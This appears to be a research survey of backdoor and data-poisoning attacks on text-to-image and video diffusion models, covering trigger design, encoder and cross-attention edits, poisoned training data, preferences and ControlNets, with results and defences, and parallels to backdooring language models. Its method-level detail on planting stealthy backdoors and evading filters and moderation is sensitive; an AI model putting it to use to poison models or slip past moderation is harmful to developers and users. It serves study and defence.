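An attacker could also publish a model with code that adds the trigger to the noise, but someone whose code runs on the victim's computer has simpler ways to do harm.

In the TEMPO-Diffusion attack, the victim uses a backdoored generator to make training data, and the attacker doesn't need to supply anything at generation time. For example, a company might download a generator to make extra pictures for a classifier that recognises road signs. The generator draws subtly altered pictures of one class at a rate the attacker has chosen, and the classifier trained on them picks up the flaw. The backdoor affects only a limited window of denoising steps, and before that window the model behaves like a clean one. Aiken and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and two sets of road signs, and report high attack success rates in the resulting classifiers. Their generator was a small model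 that takes a class label instead of a prompt, but developers use models like this to enlarge datasets.

### Changing the text encoder

Prompts are easier to influence than noise. People copy them from websites and use tools that improve them, which gives someone else a chance to insert a trigger. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) describes such an attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 that changes only the text encoder. Its best-known trigger is the Cyrillic letter "о", which looks the same as the Latin "o" but has a different character code. In the paper's illustration, a prompt for boats on a lake produces an image of the singer Rick Astley when it contains the Cyrillic letter.

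The attack starts with two copies of the encoder. One, $E$, stays frozen and acts as the teacher. The other, $\tilde{E}$, learns to minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{w}\, d\big(E(w),\tilde{E}(w)\big) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{v}\, d\big(E(y^*),\tilde{E}(v\oplus t)\big)$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of text vectors. The first term keeps the altered encoder close to the original on ordinary prompts $w$. In the second, $v \oplus t$ is a prompt with the trigger added and $y^*$ is the target prompt, so the altered encoder learns to represent any triggered prompt as if the user had typed $y^*$. The weight $\beta$ balances the two. The rest of the generator stays the same and correctly draws what the vectors describe. A second version of the attack keeps most of the prompt and adds only an attribute, such as a black-and-white style.

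Struppek and colleagues planted backdoors in a text encoder using only a collection of English captions and no images. Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics processor. With up to 32 backdoors in one encoder, the triggers still worked, and the encoder's accuracy on an image recognition test fell only slightly from the original's 69.8%. The researchers didn't report an attack success rate because they thought a single number described the behaviour poorly, but a later comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 measured a rate of 97.6%.

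The attack sometimes left traces of the original prompt in the picture, and some prompts needed more than one altered letter. It also had trouble changing the appearance of celebrities. A program that scans prompts for non-Latin letters would catch the Cyrillic trigger but not an ordinary word used as a trigger. Emoji can also be triggers, and they are too common in prompts to ban.

An altered encoder can carry its backdoors into other systems. When Struppek and colleagues put their altered encoder into an image search engine without further changes, the triggers retrieved pictures matching the hidden targets. They also put the method to good use by making an encoder forget words associated with nudity.

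### Damage to prompts without the trigger

Encoder backdoors barely change average image quality, the usual measure of an attack's side effects, but they can still damage the model's response to prompts without the trigger. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) used the Rickrolling method to tie a trigger to a black-and-white style. This damaged the model's ability to produce that style on request. When prompted for "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger, the altered model drew the cat in colour.

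Chen and Zhu call this semantic drift, and measure it with a framework named SEMAD (Semantic Alignment and Drift). The first part compares the text vectors for a prompt $x$ before and after the attack:

$$\text{SDS}(x) = 1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\,f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

A score of 0 means the vector's direction hasn't changed. The second part generates a picture with each model from the same noise, then uses a separate, clean copy of CLIP to measure how much worse the altered model's picture matches the prompt.

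They tested 120 prompts related to each target and 120 neutral ones, none with a trigger. With black and white as the target, images from related prompts drifted 9.4 times as much as those from neutral prompts on average. The ratio was 3.2 for a blurry style and 1.5 for dogs. For black and white, the worst-affected images lost about a third of their CLIP similarity to the prompt, while the similarity for neutral prompts barely changed. General tests miss this because few of their prompts ask for a black-and-white photograph.

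The explanation is geometric. Let $\Delta f(x) = f_{\text{bd}}(x) - f_{\text{clean}}(x)$ be the drift of a prompt, and let $x_0$ be the target prompt. For a prompt $x$ close to it,

$$\Delta f(x) \approx \Delta f(x_0) + J\,(x-x_0)$$

The Jacobian matrix $J$ describes how quickly the drift changes as one moves away from the target. The attack is meant to move triggered prompts to the target's position while leaving ordinary prompts where they were. The target therefore moves little, which makes the first term small, but the space around it has to stretch, which makes the second term large.

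Prompts are made of separate words, so nobody can take this derivative exactly. Chen and Zhu approximated it by swapping phrases, such as "grayscale photo" for "monochrome photo", and comparing the change in drift with the change in the clean encoder's vectors. The drift was more sensitive near the target style than near neutral prompts. It was also concentrated in a few directions, which they call a low-rank deformation.

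The evidence is much stronger for styles than for objects. When the target was a dog, the drop in CLIP similarity on related prompts did not differ significantly from the drop on neutral ones (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu argue that severe failures remain among the worst-affected dog prompts, but related prompts lost only slightly more than neutral ones at the worst 5% (0.026 versus 0.023) and slightly less at the worst 1%. The paper suggests that objects may occupy more compact regions of the encoder's space than styles do.

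How an attacker plants the trigger also matters. *Personalization as a Shortcut* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2024) used techniques meant for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures. Chen and Zhu tested one variant, which learns a vector for a single placeholder word and leaves the rest of the encoder frozen, and found very little drift. They also re-created a small Nightshade-style attack that taught a model to draw cats for "dog". Results for cat prompts also got worse, so the attack damaged both the concept it targeted and the one it used as a replacement.

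Drift may be avoidable. The first term in the Rickrolling loss protects only the kinds of prompt that appear in its training captions, and few of those captions may describe black-and-white photographs.

### Changing the denoising network

An attacker can also change how the denoising network responds to the encoder's vectors without altering the encoder itself. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023) did this to Stable Diffusion with an attack called BadT2I. It has three versions, which add a patch of pixels to the picture, replace one object with another, or impose a style. According to the paper, a few fine-tuning steps were enough, but they updated the whole denoising network, a U-Net with 859 million of the system's 1,066 million parameters.

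Later attacks changed much less of the model. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) rewrites 2.2% of the parameters without any training. It edits the cross-attention matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$, which produce each word's key and value. The new matrices give the trigger word nearly the same keys and values as the target originally had, while changing as little else as possible. This is a linear problem that a formula can solve, and the edit takes less than a second. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time.

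Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *BadBlocks*, kept training but froze nearly all of the network. After comparing the effects of different parts, they updated only 18 million parameters, all in the upsampling blocks near the output. The triggers were an invisible character, a phrase and a Greek letter, and the results held on three models:

| Model | Attack success rate | FID before | FID after |
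|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 99.95% | 17.98 | 18.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 99.82% | 24.74 | 22.23 |
| Realistic Vision 4.0 | 99.97% | 19.97 | 19.37 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, BadBlocks reduced ordinary image quality by about 4% on this measure, compared with 73% when Wu and colleagues trained the whole U-Net at the same poisoning rate. BadBlocks also needed about 30% of the memory and a fifth of the processor time of BadT2I, so it can run on a home gaming computer. It leaves most attention layers unchanged, which makes it harder to detect by averaging attention over the whole network. *STEDiff*, a more recent paper, similarly reports that much of the usual backdoor training is redundant.

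All of these triggers are fixed strings, which a defender can look for by trying many candidate words. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used a meaning as the trigger instead. In their main example, the trigger is a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. Both "Across the yard, a cat gracefully pursued the butterfly" and a version with emoji in place of some words activate the backdoor. The attack, SemBD, changes the same two kinds of matrix as EvilEdit, but trains them on several paraphrases of the trigger. Its target is a scene with several objects, because a single object leaves a conspicuous pattern in the attention layers.

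The attack generalises to new wording because similar sentences have similar text vectors. If the vectors of two prompts $y$ and $y'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, their keys satisfy

$$\|K(y)-K(y')\| \le \varepsilon\,\|W_k\|$$

and the same holds for the values with $W_v$. Chen, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 paraphrases that the attack had not used, and report a success rate of 100% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Across five pairs of trigger and target, the average on SDXL was 99.6%. The rate stayed above 90% when they fine-tuned the backdoored Stable Diffusion 1.5 on clean pictures.

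The same closeness between prompts also causes false activations. With no countermeasure, prompts that contained only part of the trigger's meaning activated the backdoor about 80% of the time. The attackers also trained the model to treat fragments of the trigger sentence normally, which reduced the overall rate to 3% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6% on SDXL. On SDXL, unrelated prompts never activated the backdoor, but prompts that left out the cat still did so 38% of the time, and prompts that left out the garden did so 30% of the time.

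Ordinary people could type such a trigger without the attacker's help, which removes the main practical weakness of the noise attacks. But they are also more likely to discover the backdoor by accident. The more common the trigger's meaning, the more users the backdoor would affect and the sooner their complaints would expose it.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues also ran several attacks on the same model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the table below, LPIPS measures how different the attacked model's ordinary pictures look from the clean model's, with 0 meaning no difference.

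| Attack | Part altered | Attack success rate | FID on ordinary prompts | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | None | n/a | 24.5 | 0 |
| VillanDiffusion | U-Net and text encoder | 90.8% | 24.5 | 0.67 |
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | 97.6% | 24.8 | 0.18 |
| BadT2I | U-Net | 53.6% | 24.4 | 0.23 |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention matrices | 100% | 24.2 | 0.19 |
| SemBD | Cross-attention matrices | 100% | 23.8 | 0.33 |

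The people who built SemBD ran this comparison, so it may not show the rival attacks at their best. Even so, attacks on a small part of the model clearly do at least as well as attacks on nearly all of it. FID barely changes in any row, but VillanDiffusion changes ordinary pictures a great deal, as measured by LPIPS. The changed pictures are about as good on average, so a user who has never seen the clean model's output has no reason to suspect a backdoor. IBA, which uses a sentence structure as its trigger and alters the text encoder, is easier to notice because it roughly doubled the FID to 48.7. It succeeded 66% of the time.

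These prompt-based attacks all target Stable Diffusion models from 2022 and 2023, and would probably require some changes to work on newer designs. In *Lens*, text and image features pass through the network together, so the text vectors that reach a later block already depend on the picture and on earlier blocks. A one-step edit like EvilEdit relies on each word having the same vector at every cross-attention layer, but fine-tuning a few blocks, as BadBlocks does, doesn't depend on that.

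### Counterparts in text models

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a language model by editing its weights directly. *BadEdit* treats this as a case of knowledge editing, the technique of changing a single fact in a model's weights, and needs only 15 samples. EvilEdit applies much the same idea to the layers that connect words to pictures. Triggers made of words or unusual characters can easily be used in both kinds of model, since both take text as input. A meaning could also serve as a trigger in a language model, because language models also represent similar sentences with similar vectors.

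Semantic drift probably isn't limited to image generators either. Chen and Zhu found a similar distortion in an image recognition model after a poisoning attack pulled pictures towards one species of parrot. Pictures of other birds also drifted, while unrelated pictures mostly stayed in place. Chen and Zhu did not test a chatbot, so it is unknown whether a backdoor in one would damage related topics in the same way.

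The text encoder attack depends more on how image generators are built. The encoder is a separate component, so an attacker can replace it without changing the component that generates the image. A typical chatbot uses one network both to process the prompt and to generate the reply, so it has no separate text encoder to replace.

Noise triggers have no real equivalent in autoregressive text models. These models use randomness only to choose each token after the network has computed the probabilities, so an attacker has no noisy input in which to hide a pattern.

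## Backdoors planted through training data alone

An attacker who can only tamper with training data has to rely on the victim's ordinary training to plant the backdoor. People who poison the text that chatbots learn from are in the same position, which makes these attacks the closest parallel to text poisoning. Nearly all the experiments fine-tune an existing model, often on only a few thousand images, so the results apply more directly to small shared datasets than to training a large model from scratch.

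### Trigger amplification

The classic backdoor attack, BadNets (2017), targets image classifiers. The attacker stamps a small pattern on some training pictures and gives them all the same wrong label, and the classifier learns to give that label to anything with the pattern. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) did the same to diffusion models without changing the training procedure. In one test, they stamped a black-and-white square on pictures of churches, golf balls and other things and captioned each as a photo of a garbage truck, while leaving the pictures of real garbage trucks unstamped.

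The text-to-image model receives only a prompt, and the pattern appears in its output. Pan and colleagues still call the pattern a trigger, as it would be in a classifier that receives the stamped picture as input. Here, though, the behaviour is activated by the words "garbage truck", which anyone might type.

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes. They first poisoned 10% of the pictures outside the target class by adding the square and captioning them as garbage trucks. When they asked the model for 1,000 pictures of a garbage truck, 54% showed some other object with the square on it. Another 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the square, although no truck in the training data had one. The model had apparently learned to associate the caption with both trucks and squares, and it combined the two.

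In total, 73.4% of the outputs had the square. The fair comparison is with the training pictures that share the caption, because the attacker put all the stamped pictures there. If the attacker poisons a share $p$ of the $N_o$ pictures outside the target class, which itself has $N_t$ clean pictures, the square's share under the target caption is

$$p_t = \frac{p\,N_o}{p\,N_o + N_t}$$

For ten classes of about equal size and $p = 0.1$, this comes to 47%. On Caltech15, which has 15 classes of 200 pictures each, 280 poisoned pictures made up 58% of the pictures with the target caption, and 94% of the outputs had the pattern. With 140 poisoned pictures, they made up 41%, but the share of outputs with the pattern only fell to 90%. Pan and colleagues call this gap between the training and output shares "trigger amplification".

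Guidance, a standard sampling technique that exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt, is probably part of the cause. The square appears with only one caption, so it makes up a large part of that difference. Stronger guidance increased the amplification, especially at high poisoning rates.

The kind of damage also changes with the amount of poison. At a poisoning rate of 1%, most outputs with the pattern still showed the right object. From about 5%, most showed the wrong object, a shift that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Outputs for other prompts were hardly affected. At 10%, the FID on ImageNette (lower is better) was 22.88 or 22.94, depending on the pattern, compared with 22.91 for a clean model. A small model that Pan and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, using class labels instead of captions, failed in the same two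 ways.

They also compared their method, which poisons only the data, with BadT2I, whose attacker also changes the training loss. On a set of 500 cat and dog pictures, half of them poisoned, 88% of BadT2I's outputs contained the attacker's patch, compared with 76% for poisoned data alone. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the figures were 38% and 25%. Control over the loss made the attack more effective, but poisoned data alone produced most of the effect at both rates.

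A person inspecting the training data would notice this attack, because it pairs an image of a church with a checkered square and a caption about a garbage truck. A filter that compares captions with images should reject it too. Pan and colleagues tried a clean-label version from image classification, which keeps the correct caption and adds noise designed to confuse a classifier. The pattern still appeared more often in the generated images than in the training data, but the model never drew the wrong object, because noise made for classifiers has little effect on a diffusion model.

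### Reassembling a copyrighted picture

A more careful attacker uses only accurate captions. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) considers a hypothetical copyright owner who wants to sue an AI company. The company has kept the owner's picture out of its training data, so the owner has to make the model reproduce a picture it wasn't trained on.

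The SilentBadDiffusion attack splits the picture into about five elements and gives each a short descriptive phrase. Suppose the original shows a fox in a striped red scarf riding a mint-green bicycle. The attacker uses other AI models to create new scenes around each element, such as the scarf on a snowman and the bicycle outside a bakery. Each caption describes its scene correctly and contains the element's phrase. The attacker discards any scene that looks too much like the original. A model trained on the rest learns exactly what this scarf and this bicycle look like. The trigger is a prompt that lists all the phrases, which makes the model put the elements back together in one image.

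Wang and colleagues counted an output as a success if a program for detecting copied images gave it a similarity of more than 0.5 to the original. They ran 20 separate attacks in each of two settings, all by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the first, the target was a Pokémon character and the clean data was about 840 pictures of other Pokémon. In the second, the target was a picture from the image generator Midjourney and the clean data was 3,000 images from the web. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the success rate was 33% in the first setting (roughly 90 poisoned pictures) and 48% in the second (roughly 300). At a poisoning rate of 5%, the success rates were 9% and 17%.

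The attack's success rate fell quickly as the clean data grew. With an average of 118 poisoned pictures per target, it was 25% among 5,000 clean images, 16% among 10,000, 4.6% among 30,000 and 1.1% among 60,000, where the poison made up 0.2% of the data. A rate of 1.1% would be too low for most backdoors, but it can be enough here because the attacker can generate as many pictures as they like and needs only one convincing copy for the lawsuit.

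The finding in the paper's title comes from a comparison of five versions of Stable Diffusion, with a poisoning rate of 10%:

| Stable Diffusion version | Pokémon targets | Midjourney targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.6% | 18.1% |
| 1.2 | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| 1.3 | 31.0% | 44.6% |
| 1.4 | 32.9% | 47.6% |
| 1.5 | 31.4% | 45.5% |

Wang and colleagues argue that better models are more vulnerable because they are better at combining several described things in one picture, which the attack requires. This is plausible, and it suggests that current models would be more vulnerable still. But the five versions share one architecture and differ mainly in how long they trained, so the evidence covers a narrow range of models from 2022.

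Each poisoned picture would look normal to a person, and its caption matches. In the Pokémon setting, the poisoned picture closest to the original had an average similarity of 0.44, lower than the 0.49 of the closest clean picture. The 0.5 threshold isn't a legal boundary, though. To check it, Wang and colleagues scored a generated picture from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Its similarity to Getty's original was 0.47, only 0.03 higher than the score of the closest poisoned picture, which they treat as innocent.

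Captions limit these attacks, because web datasets often store links to images but keep their own copy of the captions. An attacker who takes over an old link can therefore replace the image but not its caption. *ME* (2025) builds on SilentBadDiffusion with another attack that combines elements. *CopyrightShield* (2024) offers a dedicated defence and attributes the scarcity of others to such attacks still being at the research stage.

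### Features that the captions leave out

SilentBadDiffusion teaches a model precise phrases, but an attacker can also exploit what the captions don't mention. *Silent Branding Attack* fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that never described it. The toy then appeared in every test picture, including one of a campfire. The captions gave the model no word to connect with the toy, so it treated the toy as part of what pictures generally look like.

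To turn this into an attack, they used an image generator to blend a company's logo into existing pictures, in places where a logo would look natural, and left the captions unchanged. They tested eight invented logos by fine-tuning SDXL on 3,000 Midjourney pictures. When a quarter of the pictures (750) had the logo, it appeared in 10.5% of the outputs. This rose to 25.6% when half the pictures were poisoned and 45% when all were. On a set of 78 tarot cards, used to teach a model their style, the corresponding rates were 14%, 21% and 40%.

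In these tests, the logo appeared less often in the outputs than in the training data, so trigger amplification does not always occur. The logos varied in size, position and style and had no caption of their own, whereas Pan and colleagues' square always looked the same and belonged to a single caption. The logo detector may also have missed some logos.

Without a trigger, the attack requires a large number of poisoned pictures. Adding a trigger greatly reduces that number, because the poisoned pictures are then diluted only by other pictures that share the trigger. When the researchers put the logo only on pictures of backpacks, a poisoning rate of 5% (150 pictures) made it appear in 48.5% of the outputs. When the trigger was "4K, high quality", a phrase many people habitually add to their prompts, the logo appeared in 45.5%.

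FLUX, a transformer-based generator from 2024, was the newest model in these tests. With every Midjourney picture poisoned, it drew the logo in 24% of outputs, compared with 45% for SDXL. This doesn't fit well with the idea that stronger models are always easier to poison, but the models also differ in architecture and resolution, and the researchers warn against comparing them directly.

People rarely noticed the altered pictures, even when the instructions warned them that some images had been edited. GPT-4o, which checked the pictures one at a time, rejected the altered ones about as often as the originals. Filters that match captions with images don't catch the altered pictures either, because adding a small logo barely changes the match. Repetition makes the attack detectable, since GPT-4o could spot the shared logo when it was shown several pictures together. Models trained on a poisoned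 model's outputs also drew the logo, so it can spread beyond the first model.

Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, tied a visual feature that the prompt doesn't mention to a pair of ordinary words. In one example, a prompt containing both "president" and "writing" is meant to produce a bald president in a red tie. The attacker uses an image generator to make pictures of such a president writing, then deletes the baldness and the tie from the captions, which still describe the pictures accurately. The attacker also adds normal pictures for each word to keep either one from triggering the bias alone.

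For each bias, Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 400 poisoned and 800 normal pictures, a poisoning rate of one third. They generated 6,000 pictures from 300 varied prompts that contained both words, and used a vision-language model to check them for the bias. The last two columns show how often the bias appeared.

| Trigger words | Target | Model | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
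| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | SDXL | 12.0% | 64.6% |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | SDXL | 43.9% | 68.8% |
| professor, cinematic | Woman | SDXL | 8.6% | 68.5% |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | Stable Diffusion 2 | 13.5% | 50.2% |
| doctor, reading | Dark skin | Stable Diffusion 2 | 18.2% | 80.8% |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | Stable Diffusion 2 | 6.9% | 47.4% |

The paper also gives an average of about 94%, but that comes from repeating a single short prompt for each bias, so the results for varied prompts are closer to what users would see. Naseh and colleagues report a four- to eightfold increase, which fits five of the six rows. The exception is age, at 1.6 times, because the clean model already drew old people in 44% of those pictures. A success rate well below 100% can suit this attacker, since a president who is always bald would attract attention.

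The backdoor affected many more prompts than the attacker intended, because one of the two trigger words could partly activate it. The word "professor" on its own produced a woman in 60% of pictures, up from 15% in the clean model. Including more normal pictures in the poisoned set reduced this effect. The bias also remained well above the clean model's level when the researchers mixed the same 400 poisoned pictures into a fine-tuning set of 200,000. Further training on up to 50,000 clean pictures weakened the bias but did not remove it.

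This attack is the hardest of these to see in any single example, because some presidents are bald and the pixels have not been altered. A person would have to notice that hundreds of pictures of presidents writing share the same two features. Naseh and colleagues also discarded any pair that failed the caption-matching test used to build the LAION-400M dataset, and about 78% of their pairs passed. The attack cost only about $13 to $18 for 400 pictures.

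The silent logos and the biases both depend on captions that omit something in the image. This may make the attacks weaker today, because developers who replace web captions with long machine-written ones might restore the missing details. If the new caption mentions a red tie, the model can learn to draw one when the prompt includes it, and may be less likely to draw one otherwise. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a captioning model could easily overlook a small logo.

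### Changing the picture and the wording

*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, combines a clean-label attack with a less obvious kind of text trigger. The attacker adds almost invisible noise to the pictures and rewrites the captions with synonyms and a different sentence structure, but each caption still describes its picture. The trigger is the combination of unusual word choice and syntax, so defenders have no odd character or fixed phrase to search for. The paper reports that the attack has a high success rate, does little damage to ordinary output, and evades mainstream defences, including commercial content filters.

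It also describes the attack as the first clean-label backdoor for text-to-image models. Whether it is the first depends on the definition of clean-label, since *The Alignment Illusion* already classes SilentBadDiffusion and Backdooring Bias as clean-label, and both use triggers. The attack is new in using hidden noise to plant a backdoor. Nightshade also uses hidden noise, but it has no secret trigger. In Pan and colleagues' test, noise designed for a classifier did almost nothing, which suggests that hidden noise has to act on the generator's own representation of an image.

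### Poisoned preferences

Many current models go through preference training after fine-tuning. *The Alignment Illusion* surveyed 14 image generators released since mid-2023 and found that every model with a public technical report since August 2025 had used this stage. Preference training can undo earlier poisoning. The researchers poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 during fine-tuning so that it drew Donald Trump when asked for a joker, but the effect gradually faded as they trained the model on clean preferences. A fine-tuning attack may therefore be weaker in a finished product than it looks in a paper.

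Their own attack, BadReward, poisons the preferences themselves. Developers often use them to train a reward model, which scores how good a picture is for a given prompt. It learns by minimising

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(p,x_w) - r(p,x_l)\big)\right]$$

where $r$ is the score, $p$ is the prompt, $x_w$ is the picture that the annotator preferred and $x_l$ is the one they rejected. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Training pushes the preferred picture's score above the other's, and the reward model has to work out for itself why people liked it.

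BadReward makes a reward model learn the wrong reason for a correct preference label. In one example, the attacker wants prompts for fruit to produce strawberries. The attacker takes a good picture of fruit without strawberries and changes its pixels slightly, so that the reward model's image encoder represents it much like a picture of strawberries. The attacker then submits it for comparison with a visibly worse picture. An honest annotator picks the better one, and the reward model learns to give strawberry-like features a high score for fruit prompts. When the developer trains the generator to raise that score, the generator starts to draw visible strawberries.

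One common training method strengthens this effect. The generator draws a group of pictures for the same prompt, and the method subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score, then divides by the spread of the scores. If the pictures are otherwise about equally good, even a slight bonus for strawberries becomes a strong signal, and that signal repeats in every round. Another method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the generator directly on the preferred and rejected pictures. The poison still works with this method, even though it has no such feedback loop.

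The clean data was about 44,900 human comparisons, and the poisoning rate was 2%, or about 900 comparisons. The researchers tested six pairs of trigger and target on two reward models. Poisoning raised the share of test pairs in which the reward models preferred the picture with the target from 8–56% to 88–100%. With "traffic accident" as the trigger and blood as the target, one reward model's share rose from 26% to 98%. SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the image generators, then went through preference training. The highest success rate on their pictures, across all targets and methods, was 96.88%.

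The poisoned picture would probably pass a visual check, because it fits the prompt and really is better than the rejected one. A filter that keeps only comparisons with a clear winner would favour it. But the attacker needs to know which image encoder the developer uses and to get pictures into the annotation process. With methods that learn from the generator's own pictures, the generator must also draw the target occasionally before the attack, or there is nothing to reward. This suits an attacker who wants to make an existing tendency much more common, but not one who wants a specific logo the generator has never seen. Some developers now let AI models judge the pairs, and the experiments did not test whether an AI judge would also choose the poisoned picture.

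### Poisoned control images

A ControlNet is an add-on that lets people guide an image generator with another image, such as a map of edges, depth or body position. A data poisoner can therefore put a trigger in this image as well as in the prompt. Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, stamped a company logo on training photographs and extracted the edges, so that the logo's outline appeared in the edge maps. They then replaced each stamped photograph with the same explicit image. The ControlNet learned to steer the generator towards that image whenever the edge map contained the logo's outline, regardless of the prompt.

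The experiments used ControlNets fine-tuned for two versions of Stable Diffusion, each time on 1,000 images from either ImageNet (photographs of objects) or CelebA-HQ (celebrity faces). The generators stayed frozen. The table gives the attack success rate on 100 test images.

| Dataset | Stable Diffusion version | 10 poisoned images (1%) | 50 (5%) | 100 (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
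| ImageNet | 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA-HQ | 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| CelebA-HQ | 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

Ten poisoned images were enough in three of the four settings, but more poison didn't reliably help. On faces with version 2, five times as much poison lowered the success rate from 98% to 74%. Chance alone can't explain a drop that large across 100 test images, so results probably vary a good deal between training runs. The attack also depends on how much influence users give the ControlNet over the picture. When Lapid and Dubin reduced that influence to less than 40% of normal, the backdoor almost never activated.

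The trigger could reach a victim through a photograph that someone else made, as with the inpainting attacks. But the training data would look wrong to anyone who opened it, because the logo covers a tenth of the picture and the same explicit image appears repeatedly beside edge maps of faces or household objects. An ordinary filter for nudity or duplicates should remove the explicit image, although an attacker could choose a less conspicuous target.

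It is also doubtful that this is a data-only attack. Lapid and Dubin say that the attacker takes no part in training, but elsewhere they assume that victims download a ready-made ControlNet, which the attacker would have trained. In their experiments, they also stopped training early if the backdoor reached 100% success on validation images. A victim who doesn't know about the backdoor can't do that, so the success rates may be somewhat higher than poisoned data alone would achieve.

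## Video generators and video world models

A video diffusion model learns much as an image model does. Its latent has an extra dimension for the frames, and some of its layers share information between frames so that objects keep their shape and movement looks continuous. Attacks on image generators therefore carry over fairly directly, and a trigger in the prompt can make a video model show something the user didn't ask for. An attacker can also exploit the sequence of frames, either by spreading a target over several frames that each look harmless or by teaching the model a false rule about what happens next.

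False rules matter most in models that generate a video in pieces. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BadAction*, attacked an interactive model of this kind, in which the user steers the camera as the video unfolds. It is autoregressive, so the probability of a whole video is a product over its pieces:

$$P(\text{video})=\prod_{k=1}^{N}P\big(v_k \,\big|\, v_1,\dots,v_{k-1};\;u_1,\dots,u_k;\;y\big)$$

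Here $v_k$ is the $k$-th of $N$ chunks of video, $u_1,\dots,u_k$ are the user's actions so far, and $y$ is an optional text prompt. Each chunk depends on the earlier ones, so a wrong prediction becomes part of the input for the next chunk. World models often work this way, and a robot or driving system can use their predictions to choose its next move. A backdoor in such a model can therefore lead to a wrong decision, which may do more harm than generating a wrong image.

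### Targets spread over several frames

Wang and colleagues' BadVideo attack hides the target in parts of the video that the prompt leaves open. It has three versions. The first splits an offensive word between earlier and later frames, so no single frame contains it. The second adds a background object that turns into something insulting, such as a politician on a billboard who becomes a pig. The third changes the mood, gradually making an ordinary scene frightening.

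For each version, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 captioned clips, 200 of them poisoned, and kept the text encoder frozen. They then added the trigger to 1,000 new captions and generated a video from each. The main experiments used LaVie (three billion parameters) and Open-Sora 1.2 (1.1 billion), and a supplement added CogVideoX-5b and a small version of Wan2.1. The table gives the share of videos in which volunteers saw the target.

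| Model | Split word | Changing object | Changing mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie | 92.3% | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | 79.5% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| CogVideoX-5b | 93.2% | 94.5% | 95.6% |
| Wan2.1 (1.3 billion parameters) | 93.8% | 92.2% | 94.0% |

To stay hidden, the attack also has to produce the video the user requested, which it did less well on Open-Sora than on LaVie. A multimodal language model judged that 89.6% of videos from a cleanly fine-tuned Open-Sora matched the prompt, compared with 71% to 75% of those generated with the backdoor active. On LaVie, the share fell from 78.5% to between 73% and 76%.

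The backdoors had little effect on the quality of videos generated from prompts without the trigger. The researchers measured quality with the Fréchet video distance (FVD), a counterpart of FID that also accounts for movement. Lower scores are better. The backdoored models scored at most about 15% worse than cleanly fine-tuned ones, and a few scored slightly better.

The trigger can be hard to spot. Wang and colleagues tested two subtle triggers on LaVie: a Cyrillic "a" in place of the Latin one, and the phrase "camera pans slowly". Volunteers saw the target in 89% to 93% of the resulting videos. When GPT-4o was asked to look for triggers in the prompts, it flagged 25.1% of those with a rare word, 3.1% with the Cyrillic letter and 1% with the phrase. Video prompts often describe camera movements, so customers would sometimes activate the backdoor by accident if the phrase were the trigger.

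BadVideo assumes the attacker can fine-tune the model, but it changes only the data and uses a standard training method, so it might also work if a victim trained on the same clips from a shared dataset. However, the attacker decides how long to train, and the main experiments made 200 passes through the 1,000 clips. On LaVie, it took about 80 passes for all three versions of the attack to exceed 70% success, as judged by a language model. A victim who stopped earlier would probably get a weaker backdoor.

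Wang and colleagues put the total cost of the attack at $6.33, which is too low. The figure covers only the 200 poisoned clips, at 38 seconds each on a graphics processor that rents for $3 an hour:

$$\frac{200 \times 38}{3600} \times \$3 \approx \$6.33$$

It leaves out the fine-tuning, which needs far more computation. The researchers also made the clips with Kling 1.6, a commercial video generator, and an outsider might pay a different price for it.

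The experiments poisoned fine-tuning data, not pretraining data. Open-Sora 1.2 had trained on more than 30 million samples before the researchers added their 1,000 clips. BadAction and BadDreamer, two 2026 attacks on video models, also start from pretrained models. None of the three studies shows what a few hundred poisoned clips would do among tens of millions of clean ones.

### Moderating and repairing a poisoned video model

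Content moderation often examines video frames separately. OpenAI's video generator Sora, for example, checked one frame per second of its output, according to Wang and colleagues. They tested whether four models could do better when given several frames of a backdoored video. GPT-4o flagged 12% of the videos with a general instruction, and 52% when told that malicious content might unfold over time. A smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, went from 0% to 12%. Two models built for moderation, Omni-Moderation and Llama Guard 3 Vision, flagged none with either instruction.

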